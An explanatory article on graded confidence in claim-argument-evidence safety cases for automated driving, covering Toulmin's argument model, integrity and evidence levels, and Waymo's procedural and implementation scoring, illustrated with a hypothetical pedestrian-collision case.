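# Graded Confidence in Claim-Argument-Evidence Safety Cases for Automated Driving

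## What is a claim-argument-evidence safety case, and what does a confidence grade add?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The practice has spread to rail, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, defence, and road vehicles, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) is a format for writing such a case. The writer states what has to be true of the system (the claims), points to the documents, tests and records that bear on it (the evidence), and explains why the evidence is good enough (the argument). The best-known alternative, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), is more graphical and uses somewhat different elements.

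A confidence grade is a recorded level of confidence in a claim or a piece of evidence, added to this format. It may be a word, a score, a probability or a set of belief values. Without grades, a CAE diagram looks the same whether its evidence is excellent or barely adequate.

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driving. Its makers design it for certain roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, which form its operational design domain (ODD). Even a narrow ODD contains more situations than anyone can list. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, call this an open context, meaning an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time because it is too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. Gaps in knowledge leave the requirements incomplete, which in turn leaves the testing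 incomplete. More tests help, but they can't cover every situation. For example, a child can run out from behind a parked van at any speed, in any light and on any road surface, and a finite test set can't include every combination.

Learned components make the problem harder. Engineers train a neural network to recognise pedestrians from labelled images instead of writing down rules, so the images are the nearest thing to a specification. No complete definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels exists to check the network against. A developer can measure the network's performance on samples, but must then argue that the samples represent the conditions on the road.

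*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba et al., 2025) concludes that collecting the paperwork from each safety activity is no longer enough for automated vehicles. The manufacturer needs a coherent argument that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, including how far its assumptions will hold once they are in use. The paper notes that international regulation already requires a safety argumentation for type approval, the official clearance to put a vehicle model on the market, and that courts may examine the same reasoning in liability cases.

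### The elements, and a small example

A claim is a statement that one can assess as true or false. The examples in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a page by Adelard, the London consultancy that developed the format, range from "Unit testing is complete" to a claim that a system is adequately safe during shutdown. Claims like the second are usually too vague for any single test to support or refute. In their CAE templates for autonomous systems with machine learning, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) therefore repeatedly break the top claim into subclaims until evidence can directly support or refute each of the lowest ones.

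Take an ADS whose developer wants to show that it rarely hits pedestrians. The top claim is that, within its ODD, the vehicle meets a stated criterion for pedestrian collisions, say an upper limit on collisions per million kilometres. The developer has not driven far enough with the final software to show this directly and leans on simulation instead. Three subclaims carry the load:

- C1: the test scenarios cover the ODD.
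- C2: the vehicle meets the criterion in simulation.
- C3: the simulation predicts road behaviour.

Each claim has one piece of evidence. C1 rests on a report comparing the scenario catalogue with traffic recorded in the ODD, C2 on the results of the simulation runs, and C3 on a study that repeats physical tests in the simulator and compares the outcomes.

The argument is the reasoning that joins these to the top claim: if the vehicle does well enough in simulated scenarios that cover the ODD, and the simulator predicts on-road performance, then the vehicle does well enough on the road. NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments* reproduces Adelard's definitions, under which an argument node is optional, though often good practice. Omitting it here would make it easier to overlook that the top claim depends on the simulator predicting on-road performance.

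A written argument may still have gaps. In *Assurance 2.0*, their proposed extension of CAE, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give the example of a claim that a test process is sound. Its subclaims are that the test procedure is sound, that the tested software is the actual software, and that the oracle (the means of judging whether a test outcome is correct) is sound. All of these could be true and the test process could still be unsound for some other reason. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a side claim that the subclaims cover all the threats to the soundness of testing. This side claim needs its own evidence, much as a hazard analysis does.

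The pedestrian case also needs a side claim that C1, C2 and C3 together are enough to establish the top claim. A reviewer could dispute this side claim while accepting all three subclaims. Suppose the developer simulated one software release and installed a later one in the vehicle. C1, C2 and C3 might all be true of the simulated release while the car on the road behaves differently. The developer would then have to add a subclaim about software versions, or reword the existing ones and produce matching records.

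A real case would cover much more than the pedestrian example. Simon Burton, a director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, sets out the claims for a whole driving function in the University of York's *Making the case for safety* (2020). These include the claims that the developer has identified the hazards within the ODD and derived safety requirements from them, that the targets for each hazard match the overall definition of acceptable safety, and that resilient design, validation and monitoring in the field have reduced the chance of unknown critical scenarios.

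ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current first part of the international standard series 15026, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will ...". An assurance case is an auditable artefact that gives a convincing and sound argument for a claim in a given context, based on tangible evidence. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Evidence is the data the argument cites to validate the claim, and an inference is a reasoning step that derives a claim from other claims.

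These definitions use "sound" in its logical sense, meaning that the premises are all true and guarantee the conclusion. Taken literally, this requires more than anyone could know about an automated vehicle, since nobody can be certain that a scenario catalogue covers a city. The second part of the series, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), allows for uncertainty, which it traces to the inference from supporting claims, the scope and relevance of the context, and the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence. It also requires every evidence item to have a field for uncertainty, covering the credibility of the source and the accuracy of measurement, alongside fields for the artefact itself, its scope and its assumptions. The uncertainty field can hold a grade, but the standard prescribes no scale, and a note allows non-numerical values.

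### From Toulmin to Adelard

CAE and GSN both go back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s analysed how people argue outside formal logic. In an example from *Ethical Assurance* (2021), you hear a knock at the door and conclude that your friend is very likely there. The knock justifies this conclusion only because you expected your friend at this time. Toulmin called this further fact the warrant, the link that entitles you to move from the facts to the claim.

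*The Toulmin pattern*, a page from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, sets out the six parts of Toulmin's full scheme. Besides the claim, the data and the warrant, it includes backing, which gives the warrant its authority, as your friend's message this morning might. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant would not apply, such as a parcel due at the same hour. The qualifier, here "very likely", states how strongly the data support the claim.

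Safety engineers in the British nuclear industry developed a similar approach partly on their own, when computers began to take over protective functions in reactors and the older narrative safety reports could not accommodate them. Work in a European project called SHIP and in a British nuclear research programme led in 1998 to Adelard's safety case development manual, ASCAD. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) sets out the method and defines a safety case as documented evidence that makes "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Later wording on Adelard's *ASCAD Manual* page adds that the argument should hold over the system's lifetime.

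Partly to save money, Bishop and Bloomfield wanted engineers to build the safety case alongside the design, so that they could drop a design early if it would be very expensive to justify. Assessing the software of the computer-based protection system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada had taken around 50 person-years, which they thought was probably more than writing it had taken, and the delay to start-up cost many millions of dollars in lost income.

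Bishop and Bloomfield described three kinds of argument, which differ in strength. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a true-or-false answer, as a formal proof does. A probabilistic argument uses statistics to establish a number. A qualitative argument relies on things only indirectly connected with safety, such as staff experience or compliance with a quality standard. Bishop and Bloomfield also used "evidence" more loosely than most authors do now, counting assumptions and subclaims as well as facts.

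In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra later explained how CAE draws on Toulmin's model of argument. CAE's claims are Toulmin's claims, its evidence is his grounds (also called data), and its argument combines his warrant and backing. The mapping leaves out his qualifier and rebuttal. Engineers could always write their reservations into the accompanying text, and good ones did, but none of the three elements has a place for "very likely" or "unless". Much of the later work on CAE in effect restores the two missing parts. Defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence, serve as rebuttals, and confidence grades serve as qualifiers.

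### Risk, confidence and integrity level

A grade is easy to misread, because safety cases are already full of numbers and levels that mean something else.

Many claims state a risk. For example, one sample claim in the 2022 ISO/IEC/IEEE standard is that the probability of a specific hazard occurring in a year is less than 10⁻³. That figure describes the system, while confidence describes how strong the grounds are for believing the claim, including the figure. Risk and confidence can vary independently. A developer whose vehicle has a long record of frequent collisions can be very sure that it is dangerous. Another developer's vehicle may be extremely safe, but a thousand kilometres without hitting anyone is too little evidence to claim that it hits fewer than one pedestrian per million kilometres.

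In the running example, a confidence of 0.90 in C1 would mean that the assessor sees a one-in-ten chance that the scenarios fail to cover the ODD, not a one-in-ten chance that the vehicle hits somebody. If they do fail, the vehicle might still handle the missing situations well, but the case would give no reason to think so.

The standards do not draw this distinction cleanly. Under the 2025 ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, a claim can itself include limits on uncertainty. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise show a claim with a confidence attached, perhaps from a statistical technique, and then adjust that confidence for other doubts, such as the possibility that the statistical assumptions are wrong. This is legitimate as long as the reader can tell which number describes the vehicle and which describes the state of knowledge about it.

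An integrity level, unlike a confidence grade, does not depend on the evidence. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers using ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, identify the hazards that could arise when an electrical or electronic system fails and assign each a required Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The levels run from A to D, with D the most demanding, and depend on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it. A team can settle on ASIL D for a braking function before writing any code, and the level then determines how rigorous the development and testing must be. If the team later loses half its test records, the function is still ASIL D, but confidence in it should be low.

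The 15026 vocabulary blurs this distinction by defining an integrity level as a "degree of confidence" that the system meets the associated claim. A note adds that the level differs from the likelihood that the claim is met, though the two are closely related. It is sensible to read an integrity level as the confidence required and a confidence grade as the confidence achieved. According to the 2022 part, the confidence a case provides should be proportional to the risk reduction the system must deliver. An ASIL can therefore help decide how high a grade to require, but it cannot replace the grade.

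ASILs and confidence grades should also be kept separate for an ADS because a camera and detector can work exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Nothing has failed in the sense of ISO 26262, and Cieslik and colleagues place such limitations under a different standard, ISO 21448. C1 and C3 are largely about these limitations, and an ASIL does not measure how much confidence to place in either claim.

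### What form the grade takes

A safety case can also record doubt without grades. Bishop and colleagues proposed a second tree of claims, about the quality of the safety case, beside the tree about the system. Loba and colleagues similarly separate risk arguments, which explain how the design reduces risk, from confidence arguments, which explain why anyone should trust the risk arguments. Written arguments like these can explain what is wrong with a piece of evidence far better than a number can. A grade is more compact, so a reviewer can use it to compare branches of a large case and find the weak ones. With a suitable rule, doubts lower in the tree can also affect the grade of the top claim. That grade needs to reflect them because, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) states, confidence in the top claim depends on confidence in all the subclaims, arguments and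 evidence beneath it.

The simplest confidence grade is a word such as low, medium or high. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these informal judgements for most evidence, and in most cases do not advocate putting numbers on them. However, one assessor's "high" may be another's "medium". Diemert and Weber (2025) keep the words in *Certus*, a small language for assessing confidence, but define each as a fuzzy set. A value can then belong to "high" to some degree, with no sharp line where "high" begins. They try the language out on an automotive example.

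Scores rate evidence or claims on a numerical scale, but they are not necessarily probabilities. The method in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) gives each piece of evidence a confidence score and uses these scores to calculate one for the top goal. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) gathered practitioners' experience with methods that include cruder scores, such as ratios based on counts of argument elements like defeaters.

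A probability is more informative than a score, but easier to get wrong. Here it is normally a subjective probability, meaning a person's judgement of how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). If an assessor who gives C3 a probability of 0.90 is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims they grade at 0.90 should be true. Few safety assessors get the feedback that would show whether they are well calibrated.

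A probability also doesn't distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, a difference that matters in safety work. An assessor might give C3 a probability of 0.5 because good studies of the simulator conflict, or because nobody has studied the simulator at all. Belief values separate these situations by recording how much the evidence supports the claim, how much it contradicts it, and how much belief remains uncommitted. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) defines confidence using belief theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with such values. The drawback is that an assessor must supply more than one number for every judgement.

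The running example uses probabilities, since they are the most familiar. With its grades, it looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: within its ODD, the vehicle meets a stated criterion for pedestrian collisions | C1, C2 and C3 | to be determined |
| C1: the test scenarios cover the ODD | Comparison of the scenario catalogue with recorded traffic | 0.90 |
| C2: the vehicle meets the criterion in simulation | Results of the simulation runs | 0.97 |
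| C3: the simulation predicts road behaviour | Comparison of physical tests with their simulated counterparts | 0.90 |

The numbers are hypothetical. C2 has the highest grade because the developer can run the simulator as often as the budget allows and count the collisions. C1 and C3 depend on how well the catalogue and the simulator match the real world, which the developer has only sampled. The side claim that the three subclaims are together sufficient has no grade yet.

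## How does Waymo score its claims and evidence?

Waymo, which runs a ride-hailing service without human drivers, grades its safety case by asking whether a properly specified process supports each claim and whether its records show that staff applied that process. It does not use probabilities like the 0.90 for C3.

Waymo published the method in stages. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes what would make a safety case credible and how Waymo lays out its claims, but it does not include the case itself. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) added the scores. SAE International, the automotive engineers' association, issued that work as a technical paper under the same title in April 2026.

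### The Case Credibility Assessment

The top claim of Waymo's case is that its service poses no unreasonable risk. Driving always carries some risk, so the company has to say how much it will accept as reasonable. It does this with acceptance criteria, each of which sets a target for either how the vehicle performs or how thoroughly staff have completed some piece of safety work.

Waymo does not think any one criterion can justify putting vehicles on the road, so it combines hazard analysis, simulated conflicts, road testing and several other methods. Its safety case therefore has to show that each method produces trustworthy results and that the results together support the top claim. Favarò and colleagues call their check on this the Case Credibility Assessment. It covers the argument, the evidence and how the company puts both into practice.

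Reviewers check the argument from the top claim down. They ask whether each criterion is reasonable, meaning that it uses a suitable measure and a defensible target, and whether the criteria together support the top claim without fallacies. In the pedestrian example, this is where reviewers would question the limit on collisions per million kilometres and the side claim that C1, C2 and C3 are together sufficient.

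Waymo checks the evidence from the bottom up, starting with the methods that produce it. It assesses rigour, both in the engineering and in the management of the process, and coverage, meaning whether an analysis includes everything it needs and nothing else. C1, for example, is a claim about coverage. Favarò and colleagues call the check on rigour a "confidence assessment". This is narrower than confidence in a claim, since rigorous tests may still leave out situations that matter.

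The implementation check tests whether the company does what its safety case describes. It draws on internal audits, self-assessments and fleet monitoring, and staff revise the case as they learn. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, interpret Waymo's wider approach as two consecutive development cycles, one for the process and one for the product. On this reading, each round of work refines both the vehicle and the methods for judging it, which helps explain why Waymo later chose to score processes.

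Waymo developed this assessment before it wrote a formal safety case. It then based the claims on methods its staff already used, rather than writing an ideal argument and looking for work to match it, so the claims are more likely to describe real practice. Favarò and colleagues mention the drawback that the methods mature at different speeds, which leaves some parts of the case more detailed than others. A more serious drawback is that this approach doesn't naturally produce claims about hazards that no existing method examines. Only the check on the argument is likely to catch those omissions.

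### One claim for each criterion

Waymo writes the claim for every acceptance criterion from the same template. The claim is that the criterion gives an explicit way to evaluate the vehicle's predicted driverless performance, for stated aspects of driving and in a stated context. Two subclaims support it:

1. The criterion is reasonable.
2. The named method provides credible evidence that the vehicle meets the criterion.

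It makes sense to score claims and evidence separately because either can fail on its own. For example, a developer might prove beyond doubt that its vehicle hits fewer than fifty pedestrians per million kilometres, but that target would be indefensible.

Favarò and colleagues illustrate the template with Waymo's collision avoidance testing. Waymo tests its driving software in conflicts started by another road user, such as a car pulling out in front of it, and compares the outcome with that of a model driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober person who is looking at the danger. The criterion is that the software does at least about as well as the model across set groups of scenarios and road users.

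*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's guidelines for approving a release, describes how Waymo scores each group of scenarios. A scenario counts in the software's favour if the software does better than the benchmark, against it if it does worse, and neither way if the two are even. The comparison covers both whether a collision happens and how badly it would be likely to injure someone. Each group has its own minimum passing score. These scores rate the driving and are separate from the scores for claims and evidence described below.

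A group can pass even though the software does worse than the model in some of its scenarios. Waymo therefore uses other methods to examine events one by one. To keep track of what each method contributes, the 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues maps it onto five dimensions of driving behaviour:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the vehicle starts a conflict or responds to one
- whether the task is to obey traffic rules, avoid conflicts or avoid collisions
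- whether the driving system is working normally or in a degraded state
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to totals and rates

Collision avoidance testing covers a normally working vehicle responding to someone else, with results in aggregate. The tests cover severities from low to potentially high, but Favarò and colleagues mark the high end as an area of weaker signal, meaning they have less confidence in the results there. Their diagram shows strong areas in a uniform colour, weak areas with visible shading, and areas the method does not reach in grey. It is not based on a numerical scale.

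These limits matter a good deal for pedestrians. The tests provide direct evidence about a child who runs out from behind a van, but none about a vehicle that swerves towards someone standing on the kerb, because there the vehicle starts the conflict. The evidence is also weakest for the most severe collisions, which a safety case most needs to rule out. Waymo overlaps its methods so that one can strengthen another's evidence or fill its gaps. No single method can establish whether they overlap enough, so that has to be judged in the check on the argument as a whole.

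### The table behind the claims

Waymo's authors break the two subclaims down further in a table written in ordinary language, with no diagram. The table adapts CAE by adding a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments. Here is how a row for C3 might look, with invented entries:

| Column | What the author enters | Entry for C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The use the claim applies to, such as the planned scale of deployment | Fifty driverless cars carrying passengers in one city |
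| Argument | A lower-level claim in support of the one above | The simulator reproduces the outcomes of physical tests closely enough to stand in for them |
| Evidence | A link to internal documents | Report comparing physical tests with simulated ones |
| Limitations/scope | Known limits and anything the argument leaves out | The tests used dummies, whose movements differ from those of real pedestrians |
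| Counter-argument | Alternatives, and why the author rejected them | Recorded traffic would be more realistic than staged tests, but contains too few near misses |

Favarò and colleagues added these columns in response to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for reasons to think so, and a neat format can make the result look stronger than it is. The limitations column puts unfavorable facts next to the claim. The counter-argument column, inspired by Toulmin, requires the author to name a real alternative and explain why they rejected it.

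The table therefore only partly restores Toulmin's rebuttal. Its template describes the last column as notes on the rejection of alternatives, so the column suits objections that the author has answered. An objection that nobody can answer yet, such as the doubt about dummies, has to go under limitations. There it helps the team decide what to improve, but the table gives no rule for how much it should lower confidence in C3.

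### Procedural support, implementation support and evidence status

Schnelle and colleagues assess each claim in two domains. Procedural support is the degree to which a formally specified process backs the claim. Implementation support is the degree to which records show that staff applied the process. The paper includes detailed scoring tables for both. The distinction builds on auditing practice, in which auditors commonly check first that a company has suitable controls on paper, and then that its employees use them.

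The terms have changed slightly since 2023. In the earlier paper, "procedural rigor" includes how consistently the company carries out its processes. In the scoring method, that consistency is part of implementation support, and procedural support covers only how well the company has specified the process.

To see why one claim needs two scores, suppose the developer in the running example has a written procedure for checking its simulator. It requires sixty physical tests with a dummy pedestrian, spread over day and night, wet and dry roads, and different walking speeds. Engineers must repeat each test in the simulator and compare whether the car hits the dummy and how fast it is going. The procedure sets how close the results must be, and a second engineer must check them. The team must rerun the whole set after any major change to the simulator.

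An assessor reads the procedure and finds nothing important missing. The test records, however, cover fourteen tests, all run on dry days before the last major change to the simulator. C3 therefore has strong procedural support but weak implementation support, where "strong" and "weak" are everyday descriptions, not the names of Waymo's score levels.

Averaging the two scores into "medium" would hide what the developer needs to fix. The developer already has a good enough procedure and needs to follow it, starting with sixty new tests on the current simulator. If the team had faithfully followed a poor procedure, the average might be the same, but the developer would need to rewrite the procedure before running any more tests.

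The scores are harder to interpret where no written process exists. A second developer might have a very good simulation engineer who has compared hundreds of physical and simulated tests, but who decides each time which tests to run and how closely the results must match. Procedural support is weak here, and so is implementation support, because the developer can't use records to show that staff applied a process nobody specified. Yet this developer may know far more about its simulator than the one with fourteen tests. The low scores are still partly deserved, because an outsider can't tell whether the engineer dropped the tests that went badly, and the developer may lose the knowledge when the engineer leaves.

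Schnelle and colleagues also assess the status of each piece of evidence, independently of the support for the claim. Taking "status" in its ordinary sense, the report on the fourteen tests might be finished, approved and easy to find, but still give C3 little support. A draft report on all sixty tests might contain the evidence C3 needs, but not yet be reliable enough to use. If both judgements went into a single score, a reader couldn't tell a finished report that offers little support from a relevant one that is unfinished.

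This seems to conflict with the 2023 paper's position that evidence is credible only in relation to the argument it is supposed to support. The two are consistent if status describes the condition of the evidence and the claim's support score reflects how much that evidence helps the claim. Separating them is also practical because one report may appear under several claims, and its relevance can differ between them while its condition stays the same.

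The method evaluates support for claims both individually and in aggregate. The aggregate is convenient for managers but easy to misuse. If nineteen of twenty claims have strong implementation support, the aggregate will look strong even when the one weak claim is C3, which would put every conclusion that depends on the simulator in doubt. The individual scores therefore have to stay visible beside the aggregate.

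Schnelle and colleagues also discuss governance and the timing of assessments, and they intend the results mainly for internal decisions about what to improve. Timing matters because the scores can go out of date separately. In the example, a new version of the simulator leaves the procedure as good as it was, but the complete set of records now describes a simulator that the developer no longer uses. It would be sensible to reassess C3 whenever the simulator changes to a new version, without waiting for an annual review.

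The reliability of the scores also depends on who writes and reviews the case. According to Favarò and colleagues (2023), certified safety experts led the team that wrote Waymo's case and were independent of the people who had developed or practised the methods it describes. The owners of those methods and other specialists then review the text for accuracy, and another independent reviewer checks it for bias. All of them work within the company. In late 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited the program's policies and how staff apply them, and had found that the program follows the industry guidance in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2025).

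### Why the scores are not probabilities

None of these scores gives the probability that a claim is true. Suppose the first developer completes all sixty tests, and C3 earns top marks for procedure, implementation and the status of its evidence. The simulator might still predict road behaviour badly. Real children hesitate, turn back and follow a ball, and a procedure built around a dummy on a rail doesn't test whether the simulator reproduces those movements correctly. C3 would still score highly because everyone followed the procedure, and neither the people who wrote it nor the assessor noticed the gap.

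Conversely, C3 may be true even with only fourteen of the sixty records. Similarly, Favarò and colleagues write about safety cases in general that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS". They add that arguments that are poorly supported, or that no longer match the service on the road, may point to wider problems.

An assessor therefore cannot convert Waymo's scores directly into the 0.90 in the running example. The assessor should still take the scores into account, since weak implementation support is a good reason to go below 0.90 and strong support removes one reason for doubt. But the assessor must also judge whether the process, properly applied, could reveal that the claim is false. Two claims with identical scores can deserve very different probabilities because one process is a much tougher test than the other.

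This is a minor defect for Waymo's stated purpose. A team deciding what to work on next month needs to know which procedures are incomplete and which records are missing, and the scores show this better than a probability would. Assessors are also more likely to agree on whether sixty records exist than on whether a claim deserves 0.85 or 0.90. But managers may start to treat a high score as a goal in itself. Paperwork is easier to produce than knowledge, so a team under pressure can raise its scores by writing up old tests more neatly.

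Schnelle and colleagues describe the scoring as a starting point for the full Case Credibility Assessment and as "not conclusive on its own". It works from the bottom up, so it mostly addresses the evidence. Even if every claim scored well, the criteria might be the wrong ones, or the claims together might not be enough.

### From the safety case to a release

Waymo keeps the safety case separate from the decision to release new software. The decision rests on what the company calls its Safety Framework, a set of principles, methods and rules of governance. The safety case explains the framework and tests whether it is valid and whether staff apply it as written. The two share a structure, because the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to review a release are also the branches of its safety case. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues list them in the 2025 guidelines:

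| Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Completion of hazard analyses, and of the safety measures that follow from them |
| Cybersecurity | Possible attacks, their likely impact, and the handling of serious vulnerabilities |
| Verification and validation | Whether requirements pass their tests, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a benchmark in conflicts that others start |
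| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
| Rules of the road compliance | Test scores and predicted rates of compliance with traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users interactions | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Coverage of, and performance in, scenarios that could cause serious injury |
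| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" after mitigation |
| Field safety | Monitoring of vehicles in service, and action on new risks |

The top claim of the running example would fall mainly under predicted collision risk, which combines actual and simulated collisions. Collision avoidance testing and the criterion for vulnerable road users would also contribute. Several other criteria, including system safety and field safety, concern work that staff must carry out. Recording that work is part of meeting these criteria, so implementation support comes close to measuring whether they are met. For predicted collision risk, implementation support measures only whether staff produced the prediction properly.

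Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the release under review. A steering committee of senior leaders considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board makes the decision and is accountable for it. The same three levels propose, review and approve the targets before each evaluation cycle, which makes it harder to relax a target after seeing a disappointing result. The guidelines do not give the targets, so an outsider can see what Waymo measures but not how strict the targets are.

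No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues consider it infeasible at present to fully quantify the total risk from so many different sources, and describe the aggregation as qualitative. No criterion formally takes priority over the others, and one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, though single events have blocked entire deployments. New criteria usually begin as background information and count formally only after the company has experience with them.

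This leaves a lot to judgement. A committee can recognise that two weak results have the same cause, or that a good average hides a serious failure, where a fixed formula might miss both. But it can also persuade itself to approve a release that everyone wants. Written reports, targets set in advance, and a safety case written by people who are not responsible for the methods offer some protection against this.

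The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can leave dense fog out of the ODD, send the software to a few vehicles first, cap the fleet's total mileage, or assign more of that mileage to cities where the uncertainty is smaller. A mileage cap is useful when confidence is limited because it reduces the harm if C1, C2 or C3 turns out to be false. Suppose the evidence can't rule out a rate of two pedestrian collisions per million kilometres. At that rate, the fleet would have ten collisions on average over 5 million kilometres, but 0.2 over 100,000 kilometres. The cap doesn't make the vehicle safer per kilometre or add support for any of the three claims.

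After the release, Waymo compares what happens on the road with the predictions behind the approval, and can suspend all or part of the service. According to the guidelines, Waymo reviews its operational readiness alongside the twelve criteria for changes such as the expansion from surface streets to freeways. Regulators can also step in. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the stoppage followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

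## What makes one piece of evidence stronger than another?

Evidence is strong when a developer would be unlikely to get it if the claim were false. Waymo's scoring gives higher scores to complete records, but complete records can still be weak evidence, because a vehicle with a dangerous fault may pass an easy test every time. An assessor must therefore also consider how relevant the evidence is to the claim, how trustworthy its source and tools are, how much of the ODD it covers, and how independent it is of the other evidence.

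### Four criteria

Extensive evidence can still be irrelevant. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a test oracle that engineers have validated extensively against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the validation doesn't show how the oracle handles the changed ones, and they conclude that, without further information, it has no value. That is a little harsh, since a team that built one good oracle is more likely to build another. But ADS developers face the same problem whenever they reuse test results from the previous software release to support a new one.

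The trustworthiness of evidence depends on how people produced it. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon lists factors identified by the safety researcher Rob Weaver: known faults in the evidence, the competence of the people who prepared it, and the fitness of their tools. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) address these factors with a side claim about provenance, which covers the soundness of the test process and the reliability of the measuring equipment. They also suggest binding the results to the software version and test platform, for example with a cryptographic checksum.

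Coverage is the share of the claimed conditions that the evidence addresses. Ten thousand simulated crossings at noon do not test detection at night, yet they can seem to support a claim about both day and night. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this error with playing cards. Learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, and the ace of hearts is red, but the card is no more likely to be red than before. Similarly, good daytime tests raise the probability that the vehicle detects pedestrians both by day and by night, because they help establish the daytime half of the claim, but they may add no support for the night half. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want support for every part of a compound claim.

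Two pieces of evidence are independent, roughly speaking, if no single mistake could spoil both. A second simulation campaign repeats any error in the simulator's tyre model, whereas a track test uses real tyres. The track test may still share other errors with the simulation. If one team chose a running speed for children and used it for both the simulated child and the track-test dummy, neither test will reveal whether that speed is too low.

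### Evidence levels

Safety engineers have tried to turn such criteria into ordered levels. Reinhardt (2013), in *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems*, describes three schemes that specify how good the evidence must be without prescribing how the developer builds the system. The British Civil Aviation Authority's CAP 670 has Assurance Evidence Levels from 1 to 5, and the security standard ISO/IEC 15408 has Evaluation Assurance Levels from 1 to 7. In 2005, Fenn and Jepson proposed Safety Evidence Assurance Levels (SEALs) from 1 to 4. Higher levels require more diverse or more formal evidence.

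A SEAL can apply to each goal in a safety argument. The level for the top goal depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely other safeguards are to fail. The levels for the goals beneath it depend on relevance, coverage and trustworthiness. In the pedestrian case, the top claim would start at a high level because the harm could be fatal, though a separate emergency braking system might justify a lower one. C3 would also need a high level, because the argument fails without it.

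A SEAL is thus a target, closer to an integrity level than to a confidence grade. Weaver's own scheme of Safety Assurance Levels, which Graydon describes, serves as both a target and a confidence grade. Developers set a target for the top goal and divide it into targets for the goals below. As evidence becomes available, they check from the bottom up whether it meets those targets.

These schemes proved hard to apply. Reinhardt, drawing on Weaver, objects that they specify types of evidence but give little guidance on combining them, and that the evidence they call for does not depend on the failure a requirement is meant to prevent. The name is also used inconsistently. The F-35 fighter programme's "SEAL" worked in practice more like the older levels for development processes. Graydon found no validated, repeatable procedure for deriving one of Weaver's levels from a given claim and piece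 of evidence, so assessors rely on opinion.

The distance between levels is also not fixed, so an assessor who knows that SEAL 4 is better than SEAL 3 does not know how much better, or whether another study would be worth its cost.

### From what the developer measured to what it shows

Before weighing evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby split the claim it supports in two. They begin with a claim about "something measured", which stays close to what the evidence literally is. A further claim about "something useful" states what this means for the system, and a theory has to justify the step between the two. For the pedestrian case, with invented figures, the split might look like this:

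| Subclaim | What the developer measured | What could break the step to the subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| C1: the test scenarios cover the ODD | 98% of recorded traffic situations match a scenario in the catalogue | The recordings may lack rare situations |
| C2: the vehicle meets the criterion in simulation | The software hit a pedestrian in 3 of 200,000 simulated scenarios | The conversion to collisions per million kilometres may use the wrong frequencies |
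| C3: the simulation predicts road behaviour | Simulated and physical outcomes agreed in 57 of 60 paired tests | Dummies do not move like pedestrians |

Writing both claims down can expose a mismatch. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the statistician Abraham Wald's advice to the US Army Air Force in the Second World War. To decide where to add armour, the air force had counted the bullet holes in planes that came back from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 per square foot and the engine 1.11. Because the counts came only from planes that had survived, they showed where a plane could take damage and still get home, rather than where it most needed armour. The lower count for the engine suggested that planes hit there had not returned.

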